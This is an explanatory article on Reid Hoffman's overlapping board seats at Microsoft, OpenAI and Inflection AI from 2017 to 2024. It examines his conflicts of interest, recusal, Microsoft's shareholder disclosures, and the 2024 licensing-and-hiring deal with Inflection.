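# Reid Hoffman's overlapping board seats at Microsoft, OpenAI and Inflection AI

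## The Microsoft and OpenAI seats, 2017 to 2021

Reid Hoffman is an American entrepreneur and venture capitalist who sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI from March 2018 to March 2023. During those years Microsoft became OpenAI's largest investor and its exclusive cloud provider. In 2022 he co-founded Inflection AI, a developer of technology similar to OpenAI's. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in 2024, while he was a director of both companies. He is due to leave Microsoft's board in December 2026.

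Hoffman became known for LinkedIn, the professional networking site he co-founded in 2003 after working as an executive at PayPal. He has been a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock since 2009. In June 2016 Microsoft, which sells Windows and Office and rents out computing power through its Azure cloud business, offered $26.2 billion in cash for LinkedIn, according to the encyclopedia entry *Reid Hoffman*. The purchase led to his seat on Microsoft's board.

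OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders, including Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Elon Musk, wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) for everyone's benefit. Microsoft and OpenAI later defined AGI in a contract as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026) reported this definition when the contract became public.

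### What a director owes

A company's directors leave daily management to executives, but they hire and dismiss the chief executive, approve the largest deals and question managers about strategy. To do this, they see information that outsiders do not. Microsoft's directors met six times in the 2017 fiscal year and hold a yearly retreat where senior managers present the company's long-term plans, according to Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2017* (2017), which the company sent to shareholders before they voted.

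In exchange for that access, a director owes the company a duty of loyalty. He must put its interests ahead of his own and anyone else's, and he may not share its secrets with another organization. Someone who sits on two boards owes this duty in full to both organizations. That causes little trouble while their interests align, but it becomes a problem when they bargain with each other. A director who knows the most that one side would pay cannot tell the other, though the other side's board might reasonably expect him to.

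The two boards also served different purposes. Shareholders elect Microsoft's directors every year, and the directors look after the company those shareholders own. A charity has no shareholders, so its directors serve its stated purpose, and in California the attorney general can sue over deals in which a director has a material financial interest. Hoffman sat on the board of OpenAI, Inc., a charity whose certificates of incorporation said it was "not organized for the private gain of any person", as quoted in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). OpenAI's charter says "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", a line Fortune (2023) cited to explain how the board could fire Altman without answering to any investor.

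The usual remedy for a conflict is recusal, meaning that the director stays out of the discussion and the vote. Microsoft's 2017 proxy statement describes an example. In April of that year, a month after Hoffman joined the board, the company bought Intentional Software. An entity owned by Bill Gates had paid about $60 million for options on Intentional Software's software licenses, and the firm repaid roughly that sum, less $15 million held in escrow, to cancel the options. Microsoft told shareholders that Gates took no part in the negotiations and abstained when the board approved the purchase.

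That purchase was a related-party transaction, a deal between a company and a person or firm tied to one of its directors, executives or large shareholders. By 2019 Microsoft applied the term to deals above $120,000 in which a director, an executive or a close relative had a direct or indirect material interest. Its Audit Committee reviews such deals and considers whether the terms are as good as those an unconnected party would have offered.

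A director is independent if the board finds that they have no relationship with the company that would interfere with their judgment. An interlocking directorate, or interlock, exists when one person serves as a director or officer of two competing companies at once. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US antitrust law, prohibits certain interlocks, and in 2024 Musk asked a court to treat Hoffman's Microsoft and OpenAI seats as an interlock.

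### The two appointments

Hoffman joined Microsoft's board on March 14, 2017. Fortune (2017) reported that Satya Nadella, the chief executive, praised his "ability to identify disruptive technologies". Hoffman joined the Regulatory and Public Policy Committee, which advises on competition law, among other things, but by 2019 he sat on no committees.

Hoffman joined OpenAI's board a year later. The US District Court for the Northern District of California dated his service from March 2018 to March 2023, which means he arrived the month after Musk left. Some press accounts date the seat from 2015 or 2017. The earlier date probably reflects his role as a backer rather than a director. Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters wrote in *OpenAI's long-time backer Reid Hoffman leaves board* that Hoffman had invested in and advised OpenAI since its founding. Hoffman was already on Microsoft's board when he joined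 OpenAI's, so OpenAI accepted a director with a prior loyalty to one of its suppliers.

In 2016 Altman negotiated $50 million of Microsoft Azure computing over three years, and OpenAI moved its work there from Amazon. In August 2017 Microsoft's cloud executives turned down a much larger request as too expensive, and OpenAI took that project to Google. By January 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was complaining that OpenAI treated his company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", the chips that train AI systems. GeekWire reported these details after reviewing more than 200 documents from Musk's later lawsuit against both companies.

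One of those documents is an email from March 2018, the month Hoffman became an OpenAI director. Scott had learned that OpenAI planned a commercial arm, and he wrote to Nadella and others that he wondered whether "the big OpenAI donors" knew. As both an OpenAI donor and a Microsoft director, Hoffman was an obvious person to ask, but GeekWire does not report that anyone asked him.

### OpenAI's change of structure

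By early 2019 OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and its leaders judged that no existing legal form would let them raise the money while keeping to the mission. On March 11 OpenAI (2019) announced a new legal form in *OpenAI LP*. A for-profit partnership, controlled by the charity's board, would employ most of the staff and take in investors.

Investors and employees became limited partners, with a financial stake but no say in running the business. Their returns were capped. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap belonged to the charity. All the limited partners signed agreements accepting that the charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

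The charity's board had eight members. Three were employees: Brockman, Altman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The other five were Adam D'Angelo, Holden Karnofsky, Shivon Zilis, Tasha McCauley and Hoffman. Hoffman's charitable foundation and the venture firm Khosla Ventures were among the first investors in the partnership.

OpenAI's rules let only a minority of directors hold stakes in the partnership at any one time. Directors with stakes could not vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the charity's mission, such as payouts to investors.

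How this applied to Hoffman is unclear because OpenAI did not identify the directors with stakes. The investment belonged to his charitable foundation, whose gains go to charitable purposes. He would not have profited personally, but he still had a reason to want the investment to do well. He kept his vote on payouts and similar matters unless OpenAI treated the foundation's stake as his.

The rule as announced had a larger gap. It covered stakes in the partnership, but not a director's board seat or shares in another company that did business with OpenAI. Microsoft paid its outside directors $325,000 a year, including $200,000 in stock, and expected each to build up a holding worth at least three times their total annual pay. Hoffman deferred all his pay for fiscal 2019 into 2,905 Microsoft shares. Their value was small compared with his LinkedIn stake, which had been worth an estimated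 $2.34 billion in 2011. Still, companies pay directors in stock to make them think like shareholders, and Microsoft's shareholders were about to gain a financial interest in OpenAI selling itself cheaply.

### Microsoft's first billion

On July 22, 2019, four months after the restructuring, Microsoft said it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI agreed to make Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling any pre-AGI technology it developed (OpenAI, 2019). According to GeekWire, the court documents show that Microsoft also received an option to invest a second billion, a commercial license to OpenAI's technology, and approval rights over "Major Decisions" such as a merger, a change of structure or a distribution to partners. Those decisions needed the consent of limited partners who had contributed a majority of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85%,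 so it effectively had a veto.

The deal arguably suited both sides. OpenAI could not train larger models without far more computing power. Microsoft wanted a showcase customer for Azure and was afraid of Google. In June 2019, Scott wrote to Nadella and Gates that he "got very, very worried" when he examined how far Google was ahead in training models. Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, to explain why he wanted the investment. A director of both organizations could honestly have told each board that the alliance was good for it.

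On the terms of the deal, Microsoft's interests conflicted with OpenAI's. Every dollar added to Microsoft's profit cap was a dollar that the charity might never receive. OpenAI declined to disclose the cap, Fortune (2019) reported, but Hood had seen it. Eight days before the announcement, she wrote to colleagues that it was "larger than 90% of public companies" and hardly constraining, and she expected Azure revenue to bring in more than the capped return in any case. The price of computing therefore mattered as much as the price of the stake, and the two sides' interests conflicted there too. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that by early 2023, after putting in about $13 billion, Microsoft was aiming for a $92 billion return on its early investments. The outcome was much less certain in 2019, so that target is not evidence of what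 Microsoft expected then.

Exclusivity was another point of conflict. OpenAI had used Amazon and Google as alternatives to Microsoft in the previous three years. Under the new agreement it could no longer do so, which benefited Microsoft and put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

Microsoft also wanted access to OpenAI's technology so it could make products. The charity had pledged to try to open-source its technology for the public benefit "when applicable". Brockman told Fortune that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular system and would refuse if a license went against the mission. Deciding when to refuse was the kind of judgment a charity's board exists to make, and one board member, Hoffman, also owed loyalty to Microsoft. In September 2020, after reports that Microsoft had exclusively licensed OpenAI's language model GPT-3, Musk complained publicly that OpenAI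 was "essentially captured by Microsoft". The following month, Microsoft executives discussed the perception that they were "effectively owning" OpenAI, and Nadella said they should give Musk's view some thought.

In February 2021, during talks over a second round of investment, Altman told Microsoft's negotiators that he was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet", the outline of the proposed deal, and would like "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". The companies closed an investment of up to $2 billion that March and did not disclose it until January 2023. Hoffman held both seats throughout that time.

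### Hoffman's part in the deals

The published evidence does not establish whether Hoffman voted on either investment at either company or recused himself. Nadella testified that he and Scott drove the 2019 decision despite doubts from Gates, who wanted Microsoft to build its own AI. GeekWire's account does not mention Hoffman, and neither do Lopatto and Field's notes on testimony about the partnership's formation.

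That silence is weak evidence in either direction. The documents GeekWire reviewed were exhibits that Musk's side had selected to support its claims, which concerned Altman's promises far more than Hoffman's votes. (The jury sided with OpenAI in 2026, after OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's 2026 *Live updates*.) A recusal could be recorded in board minutes that neither organization has published. Hoffman wrote in 2023 that OpenAI's board had been "very careful to monitor and avoid any conflicts to date", NECN reported, but he did not describe what the board had done about Microsoft.

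Hoffman's influence may not have depended on a vote. Natasha Mascarenhas of The Information described him as "an informal emissary" between Microsoft and OpenAI at critical junctures. Her example is from November 2023, after he had left OpenAI's board, so it is not evidence of what he did in 2019. It does point to a limit of recusal as a safeguard, since a director who sits out a vote can still talk privately with the chief executive.

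Microsoft's board classed Hoffman as independent in both 2017 and 2019. The second finding appeared in the proxy statement Microsoft issued that fall, after the OpenAI deal. It is less surprising given the board's test, which was whether a director had a material relationship with Microsoft, either directly or as "a partner, shareholder, or officer" of an organization that dealt with it. That list does not include board members. The test is mainly about whether a director can stand up to Microsoft's management, and a person can pass it while owing a full duty of loyalty to another organization that deals with Microsoft.

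According to the same document, no related-party transaction in fiscal 2019 required the Audit Committee's approval. That statement does not cover the OpenAI investment, which was announced three weeks after the fiscal year ended on June 30. If the committee had considered the investment, the deal would have been large enough to qualify for review, and the question would have been whether a board seat and a foundation's stake gave Hoffman a "material interest".

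The biography of Hoffman that Microsoft gave shareholders within months of its billion-dollar investment in OpenAI left out his seat on OpenAI's board. It listed his work at Greylock, LinkedIn, PayPal and an investment firm called Reinvent Capital. OpenAI was not a public company, so the seat did not belong under the heading for other public directorships. But Microsoft did list nonprofit roles for several other directors, including Gates's position at his foundation and a former trusteeship at an accounting charity.

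## Inflection AI and the departure from OpenAI's board, 2022 to 2023

In March 2022 Hoffman, then a director of both Microsoft and OpenAI, co-founded Inflection AI, which went on to compete with both. His co-founders were Mustafa Suleyman, its chief executive, and Karén Simonyan, its chief scientist. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and Simonyan had led DeepMind's team for scaling up deep learning.

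### Greylock's role and Inflection's funding

Inflection grew out of Greylock, Hoffman's venture firm. Suleyman joined Greylock in January 2022, and two months later he announced on its website that the firm would incubate the new company. SiliconANGLE (2022) wrote that Greylock reportedly planned to help with recruiting and with bringing products to market. Suleyman remained a venture partner at Greylock and spent some of his time on other AI startups. Hoffman kept his full-time job as a general partner alongside his role at Inflection.

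Inflection raised $225 million in early 2022. It disclosed the round that May but did not name the investors until a year later. They included Greylock, Microsoft, Bill Gates and Hoffman. Hoffman therefore stood to gain from Inflection directly and through his firm, Greylock. Microsoft had also invested in Inflection while he sat on Microsoft's board.

Inflection released its chatbot, Pi, in May 2023. Pi was free, remembered earlier conversations and asked users about their lives, while other chatbots mostly answered questions. Inflection trained its own language models for Pi. On Greylock's podcast that month, Suleyman said the company would also offer those models to other businesses through an API, which lets a customer's software use a model. OpenAI sold access to its models in the same way. On the same podcast, Hoffman called Inflection's models "an additional contribution" to the good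 ones already available, citing OpenAI's as an example.

On June 29, 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that Inflection had raised another $1.3 billion. Microsoft, Hoffman, Gates, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the chipmaker Nvidia led the round, which valued the company at $4 billion, according to VentureBeat. Kevin Scott, who had pressed for Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, praised Inflection in its announcement. Microsoft was also Inflection's cloud provider, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft-Backed Chatbot Maker Inflection AI Raises $1.3bn*. It gave the startup a line of credit as well, though Inflection's chatbot competed with its own.

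### The three seats

| Board | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | March 14, 2017 | Due to end in December 2026 |
| OpenAI, Inc. | March 2018 | March 2023 |
| Inflection AI | Between March 2022 and May 2023 | Still a director in March 2024 |
| All three at once | March 2022 at the earliest | March 2023 |

The date Hoffman joined Inflection's board is uncertain. The host of Greylock's podcast introduced him in May 2023 as "currently on the board" of Inflection, two months after he had left OpenAI's. *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, says Inflection was founded in March 2022 by "CEO Mustafa Suleyman, Chief Scientist Karén Simonyan ...". Simonyan was chief scientist from the start, so Hoffman was probably on the board from the start too, but the wording does not prove it.

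If Hoffman joined Inflection's board at the company's founding, he sat on all three boards for about a year. If he joined after leaving OpenAI's board in March 2023, he never held the three seats at once, but he was still a founder of and investor in Inflection while he was an OpenAI director. In either case, he owed OpenAI a duty of loyalty.

During the year of the possible overlap, OpenAI released ChatGPT, in November 2022, and Microsoft then agreed to invest a further $10 billion in OpenAI. NECN mentioned the deal and Hoffman's Microsoft seat when it reported his resignation, but did not say whether he had taken part in either company's decision.

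### What the companies' secrets were worth to each other

OpenAI and Inflection were the most direct rivals of the three. In the week Hoffman resigned, OpenAI announced that it would charge business customers about one-fifth of a cent for 750 words of output. A startup planning to sell its own models would have gained a lot from knowing in advance the price it would have to match. It would also have been useful to know OpenAI's release dates and which of its researchers might be willing to leave, since Inflection hired people from OpenAI, Microsoft and several other laboratories. OpenAI would have liked to know how large a model Inflection was training and when it would be ready.

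Inflection had an interest in Microsoft both as a competitor and as a possible source of money. Microsoft's plans for Copilot, its AI assistant, would have shown Inflection which features to avoid building. Knowing how much Microsoft thought Inflection was worth would have helped Inflection price its shares. Microsoft could have used information about how many months of cash Inflection had left and whether another cloud company was courting it.

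Hoffman was well placed to learn Microsoft's side of this. Microsoft's board met nine times in the 2023 fiscal year, not counting strategy sessions, and he had rejoined its public policy committee, whose work included responsible AI.

The most valuable secret between Microsoft and OpenAI was still the price each would accept, and the $10 billion deal made that information more important. Inflection added a new factor to the bargaining, which was how seriously Microsoft was considering models from suppliers other than OpenAI. A Microsoft director could know this, and OpenAI would have wanted to know it before agreeing to terms.

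None of this is evidence that Hoffman passed anything on, and the 2023 press reports that examined his conflicts most closely did not accuse him of it.

### What Microsoft told its shareholders

Microsoft's shareholders could not have worked out these relationships from the company's disclosures about its directors. Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2022* (2022), published months after the first Inflection investment, listed Hoffman as independent and gave his occupation as general partner at Greylock. Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2023* (2023) again classed him as independent. His biography that year omitted Inflection, just as the 2019 version had omitted OpenAI. The passages on directors' independence and on related-party transactions do not mention the Inflection investment or any recusal by Hoffman.

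Microsoft stated that none of its "ordinary course transactions" with directors' companies in fiscal 2023 had needed the Audit Committee's approval as related-party transactions. Inflection announced its $1.3 billion round on June 29, 2023, one day before that fiscal year ended. Microsoft may have bought its Inflection shares after June 30, which would put the purchase in the next fiscal year. Or the statement may cover only everyday business such as software licenses, the example Microsoft gave. Microsoft may also have decided that Hoffman had no material interest in the deal, but that would be hard to defend because he had founded Inflection, sat on its board and invested his own money in it.

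In *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards*, Meyer (2023) offered a partial explanation for Microsoft's silence. US rules require companies to disclose significant transactions with a director's other firm, but not when a director merely backs a competitor. That could explain why Microsoft did not mention that Pi competed with Copilot, but not why it did not disclose the investment, which was a transaction.

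Other technology companies disclosed more. Meta disclosed in its 2023 proxy statement that it had bought a virtual-reality firm in which its director Marc Andreessen held less than 3% through his venture firm. Alphabet, Google's parent, disclosed that its venture arm had invested in a startup alongside the firm that its director John Doerr chaired.

Microsoft acknowledged its relationship with Inflection in its *Annual Report 2023* (2023), which named the startup along with OpenAI in a passage about AI infrastructure. But shareholders would have had to learn elsewhere that one of Microsoft's directors had founded it.

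### Hoffman's reasons for leaving OpenAI

Hoffman announced his departure from OpenAI's board in a LinkedIn post on March 3, 2023. His main reason was Greylock's investments in companies that buy OpenAI's tools. Gulf News' *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman stepping down from OpenAI board* quotes him naming two of them: Tome, which makes presentations with AI, and Coda, which makes shared documents. He had joined Tome's board in 2021, and a Wharton profile, *Reid Hoffman*, also lists Coda among his boards.

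Hoffman wrote that he had begun to wonder whether his seat might "look like it's leading to differential economic advancement". Tome's competitors also depended on OpenAI, and if Tome got a new model early or paid a lower price, they could suspect that a director had arranged it. They would then have suspected OpenAI, a charity, of giving private investors an advantage. Hoffman wrote that he could settle any such question in advance by leaving, for OpenAI and for the Greylock companies he had backed.

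According to Meyer, the post also referred to his founding of Inflection, but NECN and Gulf News reported his reasons without mentioning the company. Later accounts often gave Inflection as the only reason. Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023), for example, said he left to avoid the appearance of a conflict with a competing AI company.

A director who invests in OpenAI's customers might seek favors for them, but he generally wants OpenAI to do well because they rely on it, whereas a director who owns part of a competitor can profit when OpenAI does badly. Hoffman's departure from the board dealt with both conflicts at OpenAI. It did not address his overlapping roles at Microsoft and Inflection, and Dastin noted that he stayed on Microsoft's board.

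Both conflicts predated March 2023. Hoffman had been on Tome's board for more than a year, and Inflection was a year old. He explained the timing by saying that OpenAI's tools were becoming more important to the next wave of AI products, which is believable, since ChatGPT had been released three months earlier. The parting was friendly in public. Hoffman called himself OpenAI's "ally", and Altman replied that he looked forward "to much more collaboration in the future!"

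### The claim that Altman insisted

On November 19, 2023, two days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Semafor published a different version of Hoffman's departure. People familiar with the matter said that Altman had asked Hoffman to leave and had been adamant about it, and that Hoffman was privately unhappy. One of them said Hoffman had played down his part in Inflection, telling people that he had set it up largely to help Suleyman. Hoffman declined to comment, and Altman did not respond to Semafor's request for comment.

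The two versions conflict over whose idea Hoffman's departure was. Hoffman presents the decision as his own, writing "I started to wonder." Even if the chief executive asked him to leave, as Semafor reported, the concerns he gave in his post could still be true.

Semafor's sources were anonymous, and they spoke while OpenAI's executives were negotiating over Altman's return, when people on every side had reasons to shape the story. The claim that Hoffman played down Inflection fits some of the facts, since he worked full-time at Greylock and credited Suleyman with assembling the team. It fits less well with his investing in both funding rounds and helping lead the second.

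OpenAI's treatment of another director, Adam D'Angelo, makes Semafor's version somewhat more plausible. D'Angelo ran Quora, whose product Poe gives users access to chatbots, including ones based on OpenAI's models. This was much the same kind of conflict that Hoffman's post described, but D'Angelo stayed on the board. In November 2023 Altman wrote that D'Angelo had always been open about the conflict, had recused himself when appropriate and had even offered to leave. If OpenAI could manage a customer conflict that way, Hoffman's investments in Tome and Coda did not obviously require him to resign. His stake in Inflection, a direct competitor, gave Altman a stronger reason to insist that he leave.

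Testimony reported from the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit has not settled who was right about Hoffman's exit. It dealt more with Altman's dismissal and other directors' conflicts.

### Whether OpenAI should have kept him

Semafor's article also argued that OpenAI was wrong to lose Hoffman, because in a startup an experienced director who appears to have a conflict can be better than an inexperienced director without one. Hoffman had built companies and knew how to handle disputes among managers. Inflection's failure would not have hurt his fortune or reputation, so he had little reason to leak OpenAI's secrets or sabotage the company.

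The events of November 2023 support the point about experience. The directors who dismissed Altman gave Microsoft little notice, and within days nearly all of OpenAI's staff had threatened to quit. Altman returned as chief executive on November 22. Someone who had been through similar fights might have warned the board what to expect.

The point about motive is weaker, because Semafor gave no figure for Hoffman's stake in Inflection and a director can misuse what he knows without a bad motive. If Suleyman had asked him how much to charge for Inflection's models, Hoffman could not have forgotten what he had heard at OpenAI. Charles Elson, a corporate governance scholar at the University of Delaware, told Meyer, "You cannot compete with the company on whose board you sit".

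David Berger, a Silicon Valley lawyer, told Meyer that a company must weigh a director's knowledge of the industry against the risk, and decide whether it trusts his character. Both men were discussing directors of large public companies, but the same reasoning applies to OpenAI. In hindsight the risk to OpenAI was small, because the CMA found that Pi never had more than a tiny share of chatbot use in the UK, but OpenAI could not have known that in March 2023, two months before Pi's launch.

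### The board that dismissed Altman

Semafor also suggested that Hoffman, given his stature, might have stopped Altman's dismissal. OpenAI's board shrank from nine members to six during 2023 as Hoffman left, followed by Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, a former congressman. Wang (2026) reported in *Musk v. Altman live updates* that Zilis, who has children with Musk, stepped down after he launched a competing company, xAI. The remaining members were Altman, Greg Brockman and the four directors who removed Altman: D'Angelo, Ilya Sutskever, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

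Hoffman's vote alone would not have saved Altman. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove a fellow director in writing, without a meeting or warning. That took four votes on the six-member board, and would still have taken four if Hoffman had stayed as a seventh member. It would have taken five only if at least two of the three departed directors had stayed. According to Semafor, Altman had been trying to add directors in the months before his dismissal, so the unfilled seats mattered at least as much as Hoffman's exit.

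Hoffman could have changed the outcome by persuading one of the four. He was more optimistic about AI than Sutskever and had long experience with founders. But the four could have acted without telling him, as they did with Brockman. Sutskever testified that he had been considering his concerns about Altman for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. That period includes Hoffman's last months on the board, so his presence had not resolved those concerns.

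Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake in OpenAI and wanted Altman back. Because Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board, a vote from him to keep Altman would have looked like an attempt to protect Microsoft's investment, whatever his real reasons. If he had recused himself, the four directors who voted to remove Altman would still have had a majority.

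## Microsoft's deal with Inflection, 2024

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to him and to all of OpenAI's staff. The offer lapsed when he returned to OpenAI. Robison (2024) pointed out in Fortune that Microsoft then used the same approach on Inflection. On March 19, 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman and Simonyan. Most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees joined them in a new consumer division, Microsoft AI, with Suleyman as its chief executive. Hoffman remained a director of both Microsoft and Inflection.

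### The terms

Nadella had been courting Suleyman for months, but the formal steps took less than three weeks. The CMA, which later reviewed the deal, cites a letter of intent dated March 1, a presentation to Microsoft's board dated March 12, and a presentation for an Inflection board meeting on March 13. Nadella told Altman about the plan the day before the announcement, according to Robison.

The Information first reported the deal's price, about $650 million. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million* (2024) broke it into $620 million for a license to Inflection's AI models and about $30 million for a waiver of legal claims over the hiring. The companies confirmed the license fee to Fast Company, whose *Microsoft’s Inflection AI grab likely cost more than $1 billion* put the waiver at $33 million.

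The non-exclusive license let Microsoft offer Inflection's models on Azure while Inflection could still sell them to others. It also protected Microsoft from lawsuits. According to Siegler's *This is Expensive Coffee*, a Microsoft source told The Information that Inflection's investors might otherwise sue if former staff did similar work at Microsoft. Microsoft similarly told the CMA that the license let its new employees use what they knew without the risk of litigation.

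Inflection and its shareholders waived any claims against Microsoft over the hiring. The CMA found that Microsoft made its job offers conditional on this waiver.

As smaller parts of the deal, Microsoft enlarged its existing line of credit to Inflection and relaxed the limits on how Inflection could spend it. The Information reported that the renegotiated line was $140 million. Microsoft also took over computing clusters and agreed to lend some of the departing engineers back to Inflection for a transition period.

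A person with direct knowledge of the deal told Fast Company that it probably cost Microsoft more than $1 billion, including the pay packages. Suleyman's package depended partly on how much of Inflection he owned.

Siegler suggested that the price might reflect Inflection's hardware. Suleyman had said that the company had about 22,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would be worth $660 million at $30,000 each. But Inflection got computing power from the cloud company CoreWeave, and Bloomberg reported that Inflection was seeking a partial refund. It may therefore have been renting many of those chips.

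### How it differed from a purchase

Microsoft hired Inflection's employees without buying any shares in the company, an arrangement often called an acquihire. Inflection kept Pi, its users and its intellectual property. Employees resigned one by one and signed new contracts with Microsoft, and no offer depended on how many colleagues accepted theirs. Microsoft told the CMA that buying Inflection outright would have brought it no material benefit, because it already had Copilot and did not want a second chatbot.

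The CMA thought the distinction mattered less than Microsoft claimed. AI models go out of date quickly, so a company that builds them depends on the people who can build the next one. Microsoft had obtained nearly all of those people, along with their shared projects and the right to use their earlier work. It could not have got the same by hiring 70 engineers separately.

The technology writer and investor Om Malik called the license fee a way around Washington's hostility to large technology companies buying startups. He argued that $650 million was far too much for models that few developers used. Microsoft's explanation of the license suggests that the models were not the main thing the company wanted. This supports part of Malik's argument, but it does not prove that Microsoft chose the structure to avoid a merger review.

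The deal's structure also affected how Hoffman's interest appeared. If Microsoft had bought Inflection, he and Greylock would have sold their shares to a company whose board he sat on. Instead, Microsoft paid Inflection, and Inflection paid its investors. The shareholders were still directly involved because they had to agree to the waiver. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, later examined contracts between Microsoft and Inflection's shareholders. Hoffman's investment vehicle and Greylock were presumably parties to those contracts, but neither authority's published account names the signatories.

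### What the investors received

Investors in Inflection's first round got $1.50 for every dollar they invested, and investors in the second got $1.10, according to The Information and Fast Company. Greylock invested in the first round. At those rates, the payouts on the full amount of each round would be as follows.

| Round | Amount raised | Return per dollar | Implied payout |
|---|---|---|---|
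| Early 2022 | $225 million | $1.50 | $337.5 million |
| June 2023 | $1.3 billion | $1.10 | $1.43 billion |
| Total | $1.525 billion | About $1.16 | About $1.77 billion |

The payouts total about $1.1 billion more than Microsoft paid. The usual explanation is that Inflection still had much of the money it had raised nine months earlier. The Information said Inflection had probably not spent much of it, and *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*, a DeepLearning.AI article, also says that cash on hand would help fund the payouts. If Inflection paid everyone in cash and had no other source of money, it could have spent only about $400 million of the $1.525 billion it had raised in total before the deal.

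That is possible, but Inflection had been trying to raise more money, which suggests that it was not financially comfortable. Hu and Varghese reported in *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* that the 2023 round was a mix of cash and cloud credit, so part of the gap may never have been cash. Inflection would not necessarily have had to repay unused credit in dollars. Microsoft also invested in both rounds, so it would have received some of any payout, although The Information reported that most of the funding came from others.

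According to an internal document seen by Fast Company, Inflection expected to spend much less, $380 million, to buy back shares at $1.50 per dollar invested. That is close to the $337.5 million implied for the first round, so the document may cover only that round. The accounts also differ on whether investors gave up their shares, since DeepLearning.AI's article says they kept them. If the promised returns included the value of those shares, Inflection needed less cash.

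Hoffman's own gain is unknown because the amounts he and Greylock invested are not public. Each $10 million Greylock put into the first round would have returned $15 million. Money from the second round earned only 10%, a poor result for a company valued at $4 billion the previous summer. But Suleyman told Bloomberg that Inflection had not found an effective business model, so without Microsoft's money the investors might have lost much of their investment. Hoffman therefore had a strong interest in the deal going through, even at a modest profit.

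### What Microsoft told its shareholders

Microsoft disclosed Hoffman's connection to the deal seven months later, in its *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2024*. It told shareholders that it had obtained a non-exclusive license from Inflection in March, and that Hoffman was a co-founder and director of Inflection. When the companies signed the agreement, Reprogrammed Interchange LLC and entities affiliated with Greylock each held less than 10% of Inflection. Hoffman "may be deemed to beneficially own" both holdings, meaning the law might treat the shares as his.

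Microsoft also stated that Hoffman did not take part in any portions of board or committee meetings held "to review and approve the transaction". This was a clearer account of a conflict than Microsoft had given for OpenAI or the earlier Inflection investments.

The disclosure left out the price, the hiring, the waiver and the payouts to investors. A shareholder who read only this passage would have learned that Microsoft had licensed some technology from a director's startup, but not that Microsoft had hired most of the startup's staff or that the director's firm had made a 50% profit. The passage also listed the two holdings separately, without their total, which could have been almost 20%.

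Microsoft had told shareholders more about the Intentional Software purchase in 2017. It disclosed the sums involved and said that Gates had stayed out of both the negotiations and the vote. The 2024 statement covers only meetings, so it does not rule out private conversations between Hoffman and Nadella or Suleyman before the board considered the deal. The March 1 letter of intent suggests that executives had settled at least an outline of the deal before the March 12 presentation.

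#### The test for related-party transactions

Microsoft's Audit Committee can approve a related-party transaction only if the deal has a business purpose and its terms are fair to Microsoft and as favorable as an unconnected party would offer in a comparable transaction.

The Inflection deal was worth more than 5,000 times the $120,000 threshold, so the only open question was whether Hoffman's interest was material. It seems almost certain that it was, as with Microsoft's earlier investment in Inflection.

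Microsoft did not say whether it considered the Inflection agreement a related-party transaction. It stated that none of its "ordinary course transactions" with directors' companies that year had required the Audit Committee's approval, and then described the Inflection agreement separately. This may mean that Microsoft did consider it a related-party transaction and that the committee approved it. The reference to "any committee" reviewing the deal is consistent with that. But Microsoft never used the term for this deal or said that the committee had compared the price with what an unconnected company would have charged.

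Such a comparison would have been difficult because the license, the waiver and the job offers were all part of one deal, and few companies had made a similar one. The committee could have asked what similar models cost to license, but that would not have shown what the team was worth.

#### The finding of independence

The board again classed Hoffman as independent, along with every other nominee except Nadella. The board's test covers partners and shareholders of organizations that deal with Microsoft but excludes their directors, an exclusion that had helped him in earlier years. In 2024 he was a partner at Greylock and probably counted as a shareholder of Inflection, which had just received about $650 million from Microsoft.

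The finding therefore depended on what counted as "material". In its explanation, Microsoft mentions only ordinary transactions, such as software purchases by companies where a director is an executive, and does not discuss Inflection. The board may have reasoned that one payment to a startup would not make a billionaire dependent on Microsoft's management. That would reasonably support Hoffman's independence from Nadella, but it would not show that he was disinterested in matters involving Inflection.

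### The argument over recusal

Three months before the deal, Meyer asked governance specialists whether recusal was enough for directors like Hoffman. Nell Minow, vice chair of ValueEdge Advisors, said such directors should choose one company and give up the other seat. She argued that recusal from particular briefings or votes was unlikely to solve the problem because "AI issues concern every aspect of operations and strategy."

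Microsoft says its full board oversees AI strategy and discusses investments and partnerships with management, which supports her. Any discussion of Copilot's weaknesses, or of how far Microsoft depended on OpenAI, would have helped a director judge how much Microsoft might pay for another team. The recusal Microsoft disclosed did not cover such discussions.

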